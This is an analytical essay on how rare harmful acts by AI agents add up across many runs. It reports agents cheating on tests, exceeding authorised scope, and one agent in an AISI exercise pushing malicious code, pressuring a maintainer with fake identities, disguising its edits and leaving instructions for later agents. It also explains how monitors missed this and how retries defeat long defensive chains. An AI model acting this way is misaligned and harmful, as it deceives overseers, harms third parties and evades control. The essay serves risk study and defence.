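A person who uses agents to break into networks repeats the attempt on purpose. An agent may also make repeated attempts on its own initiative if it thinks a break-in would help it finish an assigned task. Other harms are accidents that become likely only because agents do so many ordinary jobs.

Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful in one ordinary run in a million. Someone who starts ten runs a day would wait about 270 years, on average, to see it happen. If all the agent's users together start ten million runs a day, it happens about ten times a day.

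The expected number of harmful outcomes is

N × a × s

where N is the number of runs, a is the share of runs in which the agent tries something harmful, and s is the share of those attempts that do damage. Better training can lower a while wider use raises N and greater ability raises s. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has warned that the consequences of cheating could grow even if models cheat no more often. As The Decoder reports, AISI expects more capable models to find ways of cheating that are harder to detect and do more harm when they work.

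Gray Swan's reward-hacking test estimates *a* for cheating, such as tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using. The rates for Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 in the table come from a Ukrainian report on the same test, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

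| Model | Share of test runs with cheating | Runs for at least an even chance of one cheat, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 percent | 87 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 percent | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 percent | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 percent | 4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 percent | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 percent | 1 |

These rates are for test scenarios and don't measure how often the models cheat in ordinary use. They are also averages, and the cheating may be concentrated in a few scenarios. A rate of 0.8 percent could come from a 20 percent chance of cheating in one scenario and no cheating in the other 24.

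OpenAI tested whether agents stay within their authorised scope by giving models difficult or impossible security tasks and recording how often they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0 percent. This is a large improvement, but a test can't establish that the true rate is zero. Even 100 runs without a violation would be compatible with a true rate of 3 percent.

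However, AISI reported in September that in simulations run for a different test, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain (code that other programs depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Both findings can be right, because an agent that respects one kind of limit may ignore another.

Evidence from ordinary use is much harder to turn into a rate. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public user reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier rated 3.4 percent severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and about 41 percent negligible. Nobody has verified the reports or counted the runs in which nothing went wrong, and people are more likely to post about dramatic failures. METR keeps a smaller catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, with 44 cases in which agents clearly acted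 against their users' intentions.

### Seven runs in 481 million

Anthropic has searched for rare acts on a much larger scale, scanning about 481 million transcripts from its testing, training and other work. It did this after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The scan found four such incidents, covering seven runs, and no others of similar severity.

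That is one run in about 69 million. But all seven runs came from exercises built by the same outside company, and four were repeats of one exercise in which the model attacked the same target each time. An earlier scan covered only the roughly 141,000 transcripts of security exercises in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found three of the incidents, which included six runs, or one run in about 24,000.

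In a separate AISI exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is about one run in five, some 14 million times the rate in the largest scan.

The risk in ordinary use depends on how often an agent meets a situation of this kind. If one run in 100,000 leads to such a situation, and the agent misbehaves in a fifth of them, it would misbehave in one run in 500,000, or 20 times a day at ten million runs a day. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the released models have additional safeguards.

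### An agent that keeps trying

The AISI exercise also shows that an agent can repeat harmful attempts without being asked to. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had allowed internet access and disabled the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

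In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent, still trying to finish the exercise, edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

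The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were part of one connected series, so they are weaker evidence of how often agents start such behaviour than 19 separate cases would be.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, up to three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The attempt to avoid one set of restrictions had triggered it. This supports the argument that failed or clumsy attempts warn defenders, but the warning came from general monitoring, not designed to watch the exercise. Discovery can also take much longer. One of the four incidents in Anthropic's own investigation happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

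In October, AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which recreated the exercise in simulations to investigate why the model behaved as it did. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less prominently. An operator therefore can't rule out such acts by asking an agent beforehand whether they would be harmful. AISI (2026) considers the findings relevant beyond testing because people increasingly give agents long tasks without supervision.

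Newer Claude models behaved better, but it isn't clear how far that will carry over to real use. In Anthropic's simulation of one of its own incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or greater awareness of being tested. If it comes from awareness, the lower rates may not hold when a model thinks its actions are real.

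A single good outcome is also weak evidence that an agent is safe. One internal Anthropic model stopped its attack after identifying the systems as real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same run, it continued the attack in most of the new attempts.

Monitors can raise the chance of stopping an agent if they don't make the same mistakes it does. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. Monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

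### When every link has to hold

Some of the gravest outcomes may require many things to go right in a row, in which case the compounding argument applies to harm as well. If a plan has m links and each holds with probability q, the chance that at least one of n complete attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q^m)^n

The table shows a plan with 20 links, assuming independence throughout.

| Chance that each link holds | Success in one attempt | At least one success in 300 attempts |
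|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | about 1 in a million | 0.03 percent |
| 70 percent | 0.08 percent | 21 percent |
| 80 percent | 1.2 percent | 97 percent |
| 90 percent | 12 percent | over 99.9 percent |

A long chain of required steps is a strong defence against an agent that completes each step half the time, but almost no defence against one that completes each step 80 percent of the time and can try 300 times. Reliability far too low for most paid work can therefore be enough to carry out a long plan once.

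Attackers can also use checkpoints. An intruder who has reached one part of a network may be able to retry the next step without starting over. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, each attempt at a step succeeds half the time, and defenders stop the intruder after 5 percent of failures. The intruder then gets through each step 95 percent of the time and through all 20 about 38 percent of the time, compared with about one in a million if every failure ended the attack. If defenders stop the intruder after 30 percent of failures, the chance of getting through all 20 drops to 0.5 percent.

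The newest models can complete some long chains reliably. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with a reviewed security design and no deliberately planted way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

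Twelve successes out of twelve imply a true success rate of at least 78 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level, so the number of steps alone no longer protects a network of this kind. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, however, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with them.

The objection is stronger for chains that involve physical work. A failed laboratory procedure uses up materials and time, and every purchase or new recruit gives someone another chance to notice the plan. An agent can't easily repeat such a plan 300 times, and it may not be able to tell which step went wrong.

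### Sorting harms by the reliability they need

| What the harm needs | Examples | How unreliability limits it | What helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success | a leak of private records, a fraudulent payment, the deletion of a database without a backup | it mainly delays success if attempts are cheap | limiting attempts, fast detection, making damage reversible |
| Sustained operation | a fraud that runs for months, long-term surveillance, an agent that keeps itself running without permission | errors matter most when they lead to discovery or cut off money or access | repeated searches, closing accounts, cutting off computing power |
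| An unbroken chain | reaching a well-protected system unnoticed, building a complex weapon | each weak link lowers the chance of the whole plan | independent checks at several links, forcing a failed plan to start again |

An agent doing harm that requires sustained operation faces much the same difficulties as an agent running an honest business, and discovery would also end its operation. If the chance of discovery is 1 percent a day, the operation lasts 100 days on average and has less than a 3 percent chance of lasting a year. The agent may also have less help. Anthropic's shopkeeper could rely on employees to point out an illegal contract, but an agent hiding from its operators would have to catch such errors itself, unless a human criminal was running it and could help.

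Many harms require several steps to succeed, some of which need only one success among many attempts. A person who wants a model's help with a weapon may need to get past its safety rules only once. In Gray Swan's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse failed in 1.4 percent of attempts, which would give an even chance of at least one failure in about 50 independent tries. After getting an answer, the person still has to carry out the rest of the plan.

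Defenders can sometimes make such a harm less likely by requiring each attempt to get past several checks instead of one. Suppose each fraudulent payment request has a 1 percent chance of getting past the employee who approves payments. Over 300 independent requests, the chance that at least one gets through is 95 percent. If a second, equally careful employee must also approve each request independently, the chance per request falls to one in 10,000, and the chance over 300 requests falls to 3 percent.

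This works only if the second check is independent. Under THERP's formula for high dependence, a second employee who tends to trust the first would approve about half of the fraudulent requests that the first let through. The chance that at least one of the 300 requests succeeds would then be 78 percent.
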